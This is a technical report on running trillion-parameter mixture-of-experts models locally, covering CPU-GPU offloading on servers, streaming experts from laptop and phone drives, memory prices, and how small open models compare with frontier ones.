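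Server processors have no instructions for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and existing software usually converts weights stored in this format to 16 bits in memory, which doubles their size. Wang and colleagues wrote a routine that expands each weight only after the processor has read it and applies the scaling factor once per block of 128 weights. Tested alone, the routine read weights at 947 GB/s, 77% of the theoretical maximum. They also reduced how often the processor cores wait for one another.

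The time spent on experts and attention now limits the speed. The experts take about 450 microseconds per layer and attention about 350. Over R1's 58 expert layers and 61 attention layers, that adds up to 26 and 21 milliseconds, or 47 milliseconds per token, which matches the measured speed. Going from 8-bit to 4.8-bit weights shortens only the expert time, to about 16 milliseconds. The total should therefore fall to 37 milliseconds and the speed should rise to 27 tokens per second, close to the measured 28.

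Wang and colleagues expect writing speed to fall in proportion to memory bandwidth on cheaper processors, but their own timings suggest a smaller loss. With one processor and half the bandwidth, the experts would take 52 milliseconds per token at 8 bits and attention would still take 21, for a speed of about 14 tokens a second. At 4.8 bits, the same estimate gives 19 tokens a second, close to what the one-processor server achieved with K2.5.

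### Reading prompts by streaming the experts

For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues load all the experts onto the graphics cards in turn. One thread of the program loads the next experts onto a card, a second computes with those already there, and a third frees the memory used by those that have finished. The card needs room for only one layer's experts at a time, which take up 11 to 17 GB.

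At 8 bits, R1's experts take up about 654 GB. The link between the processor and a card carries about 64 GB/s, so one full pass takes at least ten seconds, however short the prompt is. With a long prompt, the card's computation takes longer than the transfer, so the transfer adds almost no time. With one card, the system read up to 1,200 tokens a second and finished a 32,000-token prompt within 30 seconds. With two cards, it read more than 1,800 tokens a second and finished a 45,000-token prompt in the same time. The M3 Ultra Mac Studio took seven minutes to read 32,768 tokens with GLM-5, a similar model.

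The comparison with KTransformers is weaker here. Wang and colleagues report a 2.8-fold advantage for one card, but they took KTransformers' speeds from its own paper, which used Intel processors with AMX and 4-bit weights. They estimated KTransformers' speeds beyond 8,000 tokens.

Streaming also does little for a coding agent after its first request. If the cache covers the earlier text and each turn adds 2,000 new tokens, the system uses the processors instead, because they are faster for up to about 4,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens both methods take ten seconds or more, so each 2,000-token turn probably still takes at least five seconds.

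Later work addresses this middle range. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes Apex, which builds on KTransformers and chooses a device for each expert separately. It sends experts that many tokens need to the graphics card and leaves the rest on the processor. But *HiNa-MoE* (2026) points out that Intel's AMX works best with weights in a special arrangement that ordinary graphics software can't read. A program that switches between the two devices therefore has to convert the weights or keep two copies.

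### What remains out of reach

The system generates 20 tokens a second only when it handles one request at a time. When two requests run together, it computes one request's attention on the card while the processors work on the other's experts, and each request gets 16.8 tokens a second. Six requests share about 35 tokens a second, or under 6 each. The machine can also use one card to process a new prompt while the other continues an answer, which slows the answer by less than 15%.

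Prompts much longer than 45,000 tokens miss the 30-second target. Twenty tokens a second is also a low standard for a cloud service in late 2026, since vLLM ran Kimi K3 at 118 tokens a second without speculative decoding.

This setup doesn't seem to make the models' answers worse. On two versions of the MMLU test, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored 0.3 to 1.2 points below their developers' published results. Wang and colleagues attribute this to small differences in settings, which is plausible, but they didn't run the models on ordinary GPU software to check.

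Kimi K3 doesn't fit in memory because its experts alone take up 1.45 TB. They would fit with 64 GB modules in all 24 slots, and the cards could hold the always-used parts if those were compressed to 8 bits or fewer. The processors would have to read 26 GB of experts per token, which would take 33 milliseconds at the rate measured for R1. If attention again took 350 microseconds per layer, K3 would generate an estimated 15 or so tokens a second, but this depends on new software. A commenter on Moonshot AI's page for K3 objects that processors have no instructions for the model's 4-bit format, though they also had none for the 8-bit format that Wang and colleagues got to run well.

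Measured speeds are much lower. Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarizes a user's test of K3 on a machine with 768 GB of DDR5 and two RTX 5090 cards. The machine processed prompts of unstated length at 50 to 70 tokens a second. The test used the Q2_K format, which nominally takes 2.6 bits per weight. At that size, K3 would take up about 910 GB, slightly more than the machine's memory and cards hold together, so the software may have been reading some weights from the drive. That would also explain why the speed rose during the test.

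### What the parts cost

Wang and colleagues argue that their machine is cheap because DDR5 costs about $3 per gigabyte, a tenth as much as the memory on data-center GPUs. At that price, the machine's 1.15 TB of memory would cost about $3,500. GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026) gives February 2026 open-market prices of $2,200 to $2,500 for a 64 GB module, or $34 to $39 per gigabyte. At those prices, the same memory would cost $40,000 to $45,000.

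Prices probably haven't fallen since. In July, a user on Hugging Face put a 32 GB module at $1,000 or more, nearly as much per gigabyte. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports that 64 GB server modules had become more profitable than GPU memory, which gives manufacturers little reason to charge less. The table prices a one-processor machine for K2.5, with rough allowances for the parts that vary most:

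| Part | Price |
|---|---|
| Twelve 64 GB DDR5 modules | $26,400–30,000 |
| Processor, motherboard, case and power supply | about $7,000 |
| Graphics card, from a 24 GB gaming card to an RTX PRO 6000 | $2,000–9,500 |
| Total | about $35,000–47,000 |

The server is no longer clearly cheaper than two 512 GB M5 Ultra Mac Studios, which cost about $45,000. The owner of the EPYC server estimated that a similar machine would cost about $15,000 without the graphics card. A company with a supply contract could still build one for that price, since the February contract price was only $820 to $950 per memory module. Buying six larger modules instead of twelve would leave half the memory channels empty and halve the bandwidth.

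Used servers with DDR4, the previous type of memory, are cheaper and slower. Eight channels at 3.2 billion transfers a second provide 205 GB/s, a third of the DDR5 server's bandwidth, which lowers K2.5's maximum speed on the processor alone to 13 tokens a second. In 2025, martossien ran DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 bits on a DDR4 server with one processor and seven graphics cards and got 6 tokens a second, but did not give the prompt length (*6 tokens / seconds Epyc 7532 512 Go ram 7 RTX 3090*). The graphics cards made little difference because the experts stayed in main memory.

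The Hugging Face user's price came up in an argument about how cheap an old server could be. The first poster planned a K3 machine with 1.5 TB of DDR4 for $6,200 to $9,200 but hadn't built it. Others replied that one used 128 GB module cost about $1,800. At that price, the memory alone would cost nearly $22,000.

Small memory modules are a better deal. Another user in the thread bought 16 GB modules for about $90 each, preproduction Xeon processors for $100 to $150, and a used chassis for $400. A two-processor server came to about $2,200. Sixteen modules hold only 256 GB, too little for R1 at 4 bits. If the chassis had 32 slots, filling the other 16 would add about $1,400 and provide enough memory for R1 at 4 bits or K2.5 at about 3 bits per weight. With a used graphics card, the machine might cost around $5,000 and generate perhaps 5 to 10 tokens a second.

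### Ordinary server equipment

Apart from the graphics card, this is ordinary server hardware, sold for databases, websites and business software rather than for AI. The owner of the EPYC server leaves three of its 16 cores free for data processing while the model runs. In March 2026 KTransformers added support for processors that have only AVX2, a set of instructions found in most PCs and servers of the past decade. A server bought for other work can therefore run a trillion-parameter model if it has enough memory, and adding a gaming card makes the model run considerably faster.

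## Running models larger than memory on laptops and phones

A laptop with 64 GB of memory can run Kimi K3 at about 0.6 tokens a second, although the model is many times larger than that. The laptop keeps in memory the weights that every token uses, and reads the experts from its solid-state drive when the router picks them. In March 2026, hobbyists used the same method to run a 397-billion-parameter model at 4 to 6 tokens a second on a laptop and 0.6 on a phone. The laptop run used fewer experts per token than the model's developer intended, and the phone run probably did too.

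### How streaming from a drive works

The servers in the previous section keep the experts in main memory. Streaming keeps them on the drive instead. In each layer, the processor computes attention from weights already in memory, and the router picks the experts for the current token. The program checks whether it still has any of those experts in memory from earlier tokens, reads the missing ones from the drive and computes their output. The next layer's router needs that output, so the program can't know for certain which experts to read next. The time per token is therefore roughly:

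time per token = bytes fetched after cache hits ÷ drive speed + computing time

A cache hit occurs when the program finds the expert it needs already in memory. Hits matter because even a fast laptop drive reads only 10 to 20 GB/s, while the laptop's memory delivers hundreds of GB/s.

### Qwen 397B in 48 GB

In the best-documented of the March runs, Dan Woods ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 GB of memory. Willison (2026) reports in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* that Woods gave Anthropic's Claude Code a 2023 Apple paper on running models from flash storage and had it carry out 90 experiments. The first version stored the experts at 2 bits, took up 120 GB on the drive and generated more than 5.5 tokens a second. Only 5.5 GB of weights stayed in memory permanently.

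Woods then found that the 2-bit version couldn't reliably use tools. It wrote `\name\` instead of `"name"` in structured data, so other programs couldn't read the output. A 4-bit version fixed this but took up 209 GB and ran at 4.36 tokens a second.

Both versions used four experts per layer instead of the usual ten. Each expert has about 12.6 million weights, so using six fewer experts in each of the 60 layers removes 4.5 billion of the model's 17 billion active parameters. Woods reported that the largest drop in quality came at three experts, but Willison pointed out that the published checks were limited.

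*Flashchat*, a copy of Woods' program with its documentation, gives enough timings to test the formula. In an earlier 4-bit version, each layer took 4.28 milliseconds, of which 2.41 went to fetching experts. All 60 layers took 257 milliseconds per token, which is 3.9 tokens a second. Each token used four experts in each of the 60 layers, or 1.7 GB in total. About 71% of that data was already in the operating system's cache, so the drive supplied only about 0.5 GB per token. At the measured 17.5 GB/s, that should have taken 28 milliseconds, but fetching took 145. Part of the difference was probably spent copying cached experts to where the program could use them. Each layer also had to wait for the slowest of its four reads.

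Fetching all ten experts would take about two and a half times as long, and the laptop would generate around two tokens a second. More than half of the reported speed therefore comes from changing the model to use fewer experts.

Heavier compression can avoid streaming. In the discussion thread *Flash-MoE*, tarruda reports running the same Qwen model at about 20 tokens a second on a Mac with an M1 Ultra chip. The whole model fits in 128 GB at roughly 2.5 bits per weight. This compressed version scored 87.9% on MMLU and 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, which is much better evidence of quality than exists for Woods' version. *Your SSD Is the New GPU* suggests that a good 30-billion-parameter model held in memory might do practical work better for someone with only 48 GB, at perhaps 25 tokens a second.

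### Kimi K2.5 on laptops and Qwen on a phone

Willison (2026) collected three more runs on 24 March, including two of Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. A user called seikixtc ran it on an M2 Max MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory, and Daniel Isaac then ran it on a 128 GB M4 Max at about 1.7 tokens a second. Willison gives no speed for seikixtc's run and no precision or number of experts for either.

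Isaac's laptop took 0.59 seconds per token, which is fast enough to suggest that the model was cut down somewhat or that the laptop relied heavily on weights cached in memory. According to Moonshot AI's specifications, K2.5 uses eight routed experts per token in each of 60 layers, or 21 billion weights in total. At 4.5 bits each, these take up 11.9 GB. A drive that reads 7 GB/s can supply only 4.1 GB in 0.59 seconds. Memory would have had to supply the other two-thirds, unless the drive was faster or Isaac's copy of the model used fewer bits per weight or fewer experts per token.

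An iPhone 17 Pro with 12 GB of memory ran Qwen3.5-397B at 0.6 tokens a second. In the discussion thread *iPhone 17 Pro Demonstrated Running a 400B LLM*, posted by anemll, one commenter believed that the phone used 1-bit weights and fewer experts than normal, and another called the output semi-coherent. Nobody in the thread had tested it on a benchmark, and a model compressed that far may have lost much of its advantage over a small one.

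A phone can cache hundreds of Qwen's experts, because each is a small part of a single layer and takes up about 7 MB at 4 bits. One commenter in the thread mistakenly thought it could hold only one or two at a time. Another's worry that there would be no room for a conversation of reasonable length is partly justified on a 12 GB phone, but only 15 of Qwen's 60 layers have a cache that grows with every token.

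### Kimi K3 on a 64 GB laptop

Soon after Moonshot AI released K3, SQLite Cloud published WASTE, later renamed WARP, a program that runs K3 on a 64 GB MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip. The first version generated 0.32 to 0.34 tokens a second, and SQLite Cloud's *WARP* (2026) reports 0.45 to 0.62 for a later version. The program keeps all 896 experts per layer and uses the normal 16 for each token, but compresses the experts to 3 bits per weight. The converted model takes up about 1 TB of drive space.

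In a post on Moonshot AI's page for K3, the developers report that the program needs about 17 GB of expert data for every token. This seems too little for a model with 104 billion active parameters, which at 3 bits would take up 39 GB. But 55.6 billion of those parameters belong to parts that every token uses, and they stay in memory, mostly at 4 bits. Only the 48.6 billion in routed experts come from the drive:

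16 experts × 92 layers × 33 million weights × 3 bits ÷ 8 = 18.2 billion bytes

That equals 17 binary gigabytes, so the two figures agree. Bambini's *The WASTE inference engine* explains that K3 represents each token with 7,168 numbers but condenses them to 3,584 before passing them to the experts. If the experts worked with all 7,168 numbers, the 17 gigabytes would double.

A drive that reads 7 GB/s would need 2.6 seconds to supply the 18.2 GB for each token, limiting K3 to just under 0.4 tokens a second before any caching. The M5 Pro laptop's drive reads 12.78 GB/s, which raises the limit to 0.7. In one example, the later version took 27 seconds to produce a 16-token answer, or 1.7 seconds per token. On average, 38% of the experts it needed were already in memory, which left about 0.9 seconds of reading per token.

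The developers checked the program's calculations against a standard implementation and found differences of less than four millionths. A match that close is possible only if both used the same compressed weights, so the test shows that the program works correctly but doesn't measure how much worse K3 performs with its experts stored at 3 bits.

*Strata* describes a program that makes no such cuts. It stores weights at 4 bits or more and always uses the model's full number of experts. On a workstation with 251 GiB of memory and three graphics cards, K3 took 38.6 seconds per token. Each token's experts take up about 26 GB at K3's original precision, so the data arrived at less than 0.7 GB/s. GLM-5.2 ran much faster on the same machine, at 0.283 tokens per second (about 3.5 seconds per token) after a 30-token prompt. The program read about 7 GB per token from storage in that test, or 2 GB/s,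 so its support for K3 was probably still inefficient.

### Caching popular experts

K3 uses some experts far more often than others, so keeping the popular ones in memory should save a lot of reading, but a laptop can hold very few. In mlx-community's sample, described earlier, the best possible choice of 160 experts per layer would cover 54% of the router's picks. At 3 bits, those experts would take up 182 GB. The 64 GB laptop has room for about 18 GB, which is under 2% of K3's experts and barely more than a single token needs.

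Most of the hits must therefore come from neighboring tokens that use the same experts. The developers found that in Kimi Linear, a related model with 48 billion parameters, the next token reused 33.6% of experts. They expect less reuse in K3 because it has many more experts.

The later version's measurements show how little a larger cache helps:

| Expert cache | Experts found in memory | Writing speed |
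|---|---|---|
| 3.3 GB | 29% | 0.56–0.58 tokens/s |
| 17.3 GB | 36% | 0.63 tokens/s |
| 23.3 GB | 38% | 0.07–0.09 tokens/s |
| 29.3 GB | 41% | 0.07–0.08 tokens/s |

With the two largest caches, the laptop ran short of memory. macOS began compressing memory and moving parts of it to the drive, so the program often had to wait even for experts that were in its cache.

More memory would help, though perhaps less than some people hope. A review on Moonshot AI's page, written with the help of an AI model, projects that a 128 GB machine would find 84% of the experts it needs in a 52 GB cache. That looks far too high, because the cache would hold only about 5% of K3's experts. Woods' laptop reached 71%, but its cache held about a sixth of a much smaller model.

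### Predicting the next experts

*WARP* predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them while the processor is still busy, before the router has chosen. The router still makes the final choice, so a wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't change the answer. At best, prediction reduces the total time to the reading time or the computing time, whichever is longer, so it can at most double the speed.

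Woods tried several kinds of prediction, and none helped. Guessing that a token would reuse the previous token's experts was right only 25% of the time and made the program 18% slower. A small trained predictor was right 31% of the time. Even reading the right experts early didn't help, because the drive and the graphics processor share memory, and reading during a calculation slowed the graphics processor by 73%. WARP does its calculations on the main processor, which may be why early reading works better for it.

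Speculative decoding only broke even for Woods, because each extra token needs experts of its own. But neighboring tokens share more experts than they would by chance. In *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box*, Xia, Hao and colleagues (2026) recorded the router's choices during a coding session with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which uses six of 256 experts per layer for each token. Sixteen tokens together used an average of 51.6 different experts per layer, compared with about 81 if the choices had been random. Processing the 16 tokens separately would mean reading 96 experts per layer, so processing them together would nearly halve the expert data read per token. Processing a prompt gets the full benefit, while speculative decoding loses part of it whenever the model rejects a guess.

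### Fewer bits or fewer experts

Reducing the weights from 3 bits to 2 would cut the data K3 reads per token from 18 to 12 GB. WARP's developers considered this the most promising direction but hadn't found a safe way to do it. They also tried 3 bits for the weights that stay in memory. This freed more than 6 GB for the cache, but those weights took longer to unpack, which slowed the program, and text quality collapsed; Moonshot had trained only K3's experts to tolerate low precision.

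Using fewer experts is easier, since it takes only a change of one setting. WARP's developers measured the effect on speed and on the model's predictions for the next token:

| Experts per layer | Writing speed | Divergence from normal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.59 tokens/s | 0 |
| 12 | 0.70 tokens/s | 0.007 |
| 8 | 0.89 tokens/s | 0.037 |
| 4 | 1.06 tokens/s | 0.118 |

With eight experts, K3 gave its usual answers to the few prompts tested. With four, its next-token predictions still looked fairly close to normal, but it stopped following the prompt within a few tokens. Checking one token at a time can therefore miss a serious failure. For the same reason, Woods' Qwen run, which dropped 60% of the routed experts, would benefit from better tests.

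### Faster drives

Drive speed matters at the low end. An external USB drive reached only 0.94 GB/s with the read pattern K3 needs, and each token took 13 seconds.

At the high end, work other than reading from the drive soon limits speed. Cutting K3 from 16 experts to four removes three-quarters of both the reading and the experts' arithmetic, but it less than doubles the speed. If the trend in the table continued down to zero experts, each token would still take about 0.7 seconds, so even a drive that read instantly would leave this laptop below 1.5 tokens a second with the current program. Reading the always-used weights from memory should take only about a tenth of a second, so better software could raise that limit considerably. Graphics processors haven't helped so far. WARP's version for Apple's graphics processors ran 22% slower than its version for the main processor, because K3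 needs hundreds of small calculations in sequence.

Models that need less data per token can already run faster. *DwarfStar*, a program designed mainly for DeepSeek's V4 models, can stream experts from the drive and loads the most often used ones in advance. Backlist's *SSD Streamed Dwarf Start by* (2026) relays estimates that a MacBook with an M5 Max chip generates about 14 tokens a second running V4 Flash with 64 GB of memory, and 4 running the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro with 128 GB. At 2 bits per weight, V4 Pro needs about 6 GB of expert weights per token. Without a cache, generating 4 tokens a second would require reading 24 GB/s from the drive, so at least some of the experts would have to come from memory. When V4 Flash fits entirely in memory, the same chip generates 39 tokens a second after a short prompt.

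### What such speeds are good for

The table shows what three of the measured speeds mean in practice:

| | K3 at 0.6 tokens/s | K2.5 at 1.7 tokens/s | Qwen 397B at 4.4 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer of 150 tokens | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 34 seconds |
| 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 4.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 38 minutes |
| Output in an eight-hour night | 17,000 tokens | 49,000 tokens | 127,000 tokens |

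At 0.6 tokens a second, K3 could work through one hard question overnight if the question is short and the reasoning isn't too long. It could also draft a short report from a page of notes or give a second opinion on a confidential document of similar length. *DwarfStar* recommends streaming V4 Pro only for "inspection and occasional work", and Bambini considers K3 at its initial speed unsuitable for most interactive uses.

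Long prompts are a bigger obstacle than long answers. The first version of WASTE processed prompts at 0.47 tokens a second, according to the review on Moonshot AI's page. At that speed, the 24,000 tokens of instructions that Moonshot's coding agent sends would take 14 hours to process. Even if the later version is twice as fast, running a coding agent is impractical. K3 also needs about 12 minutes to process a moderately sized image, which counts as 256 tokens at about 2.8 seconds each.

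Streaming doesn't save much money either. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, the 17,000 tokens K3 can generate overnight would cost about 26 cents online. The better reasons to run it this way are to keep the text private, to work without an internet connection or to use a model that no company can withdraw.

### High-bandwidth flash

Flash, the kind of memory in solid-state drives, is cheap and holds a lot of data, but ordinary drives read it too slowly for K3. High-bandwidth flash (HBF), a proposed type of memory, would stack many flash chips in one package close to the processor. Xia and colleagues assume that each package holds 512 GB and reads data at 1.6 TB/s, about 125 times as fast as the drive in the M5 Pro laptop.

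In a September 2026 study, they examined what else a machine would need if it kept all of a model's weights in HBF and used ordinary memory (DRAM) only for the KV cache and other temporary data. They simulated a small machine running K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on three recorded agent sessions of 29 to 52 turns, with contexts of up to 261,000 tokens. Eight copies of each session ran at once. They looked for the cheapest memory that would make a session take at most 10% longer than it would with plenty of DRAM bandwidth.

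The DRAM could be much slower than the memory on data-center GPUs, which can read their whole memory 33 times a second. With 256 GB of DRAM, K3 needed enough bandwidth to read all of it 1.4 times a second, or 0.36 TB/s. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed enough to read it 4 times a second, or about 1 TB/s. An M3 Ultra Mac Studio has more than twice the 0.36 TB/s that K3 needed. One person would also need much less than 256 GB, since a million-token conversation with K3 takes 29 GB.

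The connection to the flash also did not need to be as fast as expected. Six packages met the target when each sent the processor 384 GB/s, less than a quarter of what it could read internally, for a total of 2.3 TB/s. K3 reads 137 GB of weights per token at its released precision, so that total would allow one user about 17 tokens a second without speculative decoding. Sessions that spent more of their time writing needed faster connections.

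Xia and colleagues got these results from a simulation, without testing a physical HBF machine. They used the DeepSeek V4 Flash recording to estimate how K3 spreads its tokens among experts, so K3's real needs may differ. They also didn't calculate the machine's price or power use, which would largely determine whether anyone could put one in a home or office. The technical standard for HBF was still unfinished in August 2026, when the Open Compute Project, an industry group, published version 0.7.

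## Whether desktop machines are catching up with the largest models

The largest open-weight models are outgrowing desktop machines, but the models that desktops can run are roughly keeping pace in ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the largest leading open model grew from 671 billion parameters to 2.78 trillion. The most memory Apple offers in one desktop stayed at 512 GB, and its price more than doubled. Meanwhile, small models improved so much that one with 27 billion parameters, which fits on a gaming graphics card, came within a point of far larger ones on a widely used index.

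The table shows the largest model with a published speed on each kind of machine. All the machines except the laptop held the whole model in memory.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Price per GB | Largest model | Bits per weight | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMKtec EVO-X2 | 128 GB | 0.26 TB/s | $3,500 | $27 | Qwen3-235B | at most 3.5 | 11 tokens/s |
| GB10 box | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | $5,999–7,901 | $47–62 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 300 billion | about 2 | 20 tokens/s |
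| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 0.82 TB/s | $9,499 in 2025 | $19 | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 3.3 | 21 tokens/s |
| Four such Macs | 2,048 GB | 3.3 TB/s combined | $64,000 | $31 | Kimi K3, 2.78 trillion | 2.35 | 15 tokens/s |
| Sixteen DGX Sparks | 2,048 GB | 4.4 TB/s combined | about $100,000 | $49 | Kimi K3, 2.78 trillion | 4.5 | 21 tokens/s |
| Four RTX PRO 6000 cards | 384 GB | 7.2 TB/s combined | $34,000–38,000, cards only | $89–99 | a 397-billion model | not given | 50 tokens/s |
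| DGX Station | 748 GB | 7.1 TB/s for a third of it, 0.4 for the rest | $97,000–117,000 | $129–156 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | not given | 40–50 tokens/s, all users |
| One-processor server with an RTX PRO 6000 | 864 GB | 0.61 TB/s main, 1.8 card | $43,000–47,000 | $50–54 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | about 4.3 | 20 tokens/s |
| Two-processor server with two RTX 5090 cards | 1,216 GB | 1.2 TB/s main | $40,000–45,000 for main memory alone | $34–39, main memory only | Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 8 | 22 tokens/s |
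| MacBook Pro, M5 Pro | 64 GB | 0.013 TB/s from its drive | – | – | Kimi K3, 2.78 trillion | 3 | 0.6 tokens/s |

Most of these machines generate about 20 tokens a second with their largest model. Spending more mainly lets you run a larger model or compress it less. The sixteen Sparks cost almost thirty times as much as the EVO-X2 and are only twice as fast, but their model is twelve times as large and runs at the precision it was released in.

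Memory prices per gigabyte vary much more than memory speeds. Fast memory on graphics cards costs around $90 or more per gigabyte, while the slow memory in the EVO-X2 costs $27. The M3 Ultra Mac looks like the best value by far, but only at its 2025 price, which was lower per gigabyte than the EVO-X2's for three times the bandwidth. Its successor costs $44 per gigabyte, close to the cheapest GB10 box.

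The speeds are only roughly comparable. Prompts ranged from a few words to about 9,000 tokens, and the length is unknown for four of the machines. Speculative decoding also made the Sparks faster.

### Model size against desktop memory

The next table tracks the largest leading open model over two years. In the decimal gigabytes used for model file sizes, a "512 GB" Mac holds about 550 GB and a "192 GB" Mac about 206 GB. The last column gives the precision at which the weights alone would fill one Mac.

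| Model | Released | Parameters | Size as released | Largest Mac | Macs needed | Bits per weight to fit one Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 810 GB | 192 GB | 4 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | about 690 GB | 512 GB from March | 2 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 959 GB | 512 GB | 2 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 1,560 GB | 512 GB | 3 | 1.6 |

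From R1 to K3, the number of parameters grew by a factor of 4.1, doubling about every nine months. The download grew by a factor of only 2.3, because DeepSeek released R1 at about 8 bits per weight and Moonshot released K3 at about 4.5. Running the model exactly as released therefore takes three Macs instead of two.

This saving doesn't help an owner who was compressing models anyway. R1 fit on one Mac once compressed to 4.5 bits, but K3 already comes at 4.5 bits. Unsloth's measurements suggest that compressing it to 1.6 bits would lose much more accuracy.

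Memory bandwidth has fallen behind too. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, 2.8 times as many as R1's 37 billion, while the bandwidth of Apple's largest desktop has grown by a factor of 1.5. With all weights at 4.5 bits, the maximum speed falls from 39 tokens a second for R1 on an M3 Ultra to about 20 for K3 on an M5 Ultra, if the M5 Ultra had enough memory to hold the model.

The trend looks better for desktops when measured from an earlier date. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B would have filled four of the largest Macs, more Macs than K3 needs now. It was also a dense model, so even a 4-bit copy would have been limited to about four tokens a second. In March 2025, Apple raised the maximum memory from 192 to 512 GB, which put desktops well ahead for a while, but that lead has been shrinking since as models have grown.

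Much of the recent growth in model size comes from one company, whose K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, the next-largest family (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Most other leading models are much smaller, but several are still slightly too large for one Mac. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and takes up about 493 GB at roughly 4 bits. Apple's machine-learning team says it can't fit on a single machine once working memory is added, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Meta's instructions call for two 512 GB Macs or four with 256 GB.

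### The price of memory

In March 2025, a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory cost $9,499. MacRumors' *A Maxed Out M3 Ultra Mac Studio Will Cost You $14,099* (2025) breaks that price into $3,999 for the basic M3 Ultra machine, $1,500 for the faster version of the chip and $4,000 for the extra memory.

Apple stopped selling the 512 GB version a year later because of a shortage of memory chips, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM* (2026). By May 2026 Apple had also dropped the 256 GB version, leaving 96 GB as the only choice with an M3 Ultra, and in June it raised that machine's price by $1,300. When Moonshot released K3 in July, Apple was not selling any new 512 GB Macs. It brought the option back on 28 October with the M5 Ultra, at $22,299.

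TechRadar calculates that going from 96 to 512 GB of memory cost $9.62 per gigabyte on the M3 Ultra and $37.26 on the M5 Ultra, 3.9 times as much. On the M5 Ultra, the first 160 GB of extra memory costs $25 per gigabyte and the next 256 GB about $45, possibly because the densest memory chips are especially scarce. As a result, two 256 GB machines cost $701 less than one with 512 GB (Udinmwen, 2026, *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*). Together they also have twice the bandwidth and graphics cores, but the owner has to link them and accept the delays described earlier.

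Apple's increase is close to the market's. According to IDC figures cited by TechRadar, memory costs rose roughly 350% in a year, to 4.5 times their earlier level. Prices of GB10 boxes and server memory have also risen steeply.

Data centers are a large part of the cause. The same few manufacturers make memory for AI servers and for desktops, and AI companies will pay more for it than most computer buyers will.

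The end of the shortage is hard to predict. In July Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, called the market "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing", which implies that prices will eventually fall. None of the remarks TechRadar quotes includes a date, though. New memory factories take years to build, so supply can't respond quickly.

The shortage has raised the cost of running the leading open model more than the growth in model size has. In March 2025, two Macs that could together hold R1 as released cost about $19,000. Three that could together hold K3 now cost about $67,000, but would have cost $28,500 at the 2025 price. The comparison is slightly unfair to Apple because the newer machines are also faster.

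If memory upgrades returned to their 2025 price, a 512 GB M5 Ultra would cost about $10,800 but hold only about a third of K3.

### What one gaming card can run

A buyer who doesn't need the largest model can look for the best one that fits on their machine. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that a single RTX 5090, a 32 GB graphics card that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

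Epoch first worked out how large a model the card could hold. It set aside 2 GiB for software and 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token conversation, and assumed each weight takes about 4.3 bits. That left room for about 40 billion parameters. The limit for the previous card, the 24 GB RTX 4090, was about 28 billion. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the best open models under those limits and another to the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between them.

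| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

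Epoch warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since tuning for exam questions does little to win votes. But small models were catching up on LM Arena too, gaining 125 points a year while the best models gained 80.

The estimate has two other weaknesses. The scores came from published tests, presumably of uncompressed models, while the card would run 4-bit copies. Reasoning models also often write far more than 8,000 tokens. Epoch notes that a 20,000-token answer could need 15 GiB of cache. By the same formula, the card would then hold a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Newer designs with smaller caches reduce this problem.

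A year later, the best model for such a card was Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Willison (2026) reports that in August it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. That was one point below both GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out in early March 2026. If Qwen is almost level with GLM-5.2, it was about five and a half months behind the frontier in mid-August, or slightly more. Epoch's earlier figure for the same index was 6.3 months. Since the two methods are only loosely comparable, the lag has probably stayed about the same.

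Progress was still faster than at least one expert expected. At a mid-2026 conference, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, an estimate he considered conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). By August, a model that fits on that card had nearly matched GLM-5.2 on this one index.

Scores like these can hide large differences in ordinary work. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using small Qwen models at a software company. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still couldn't trust the model to work unsupervised. It sometimes got stuck in loops or made things up, most often when compressed to fit a consumer card. This is one company's experience with a slightly older model, but short benchmark questions don't test this kind of long, unsupervised work.

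### How far behind open models of any size are

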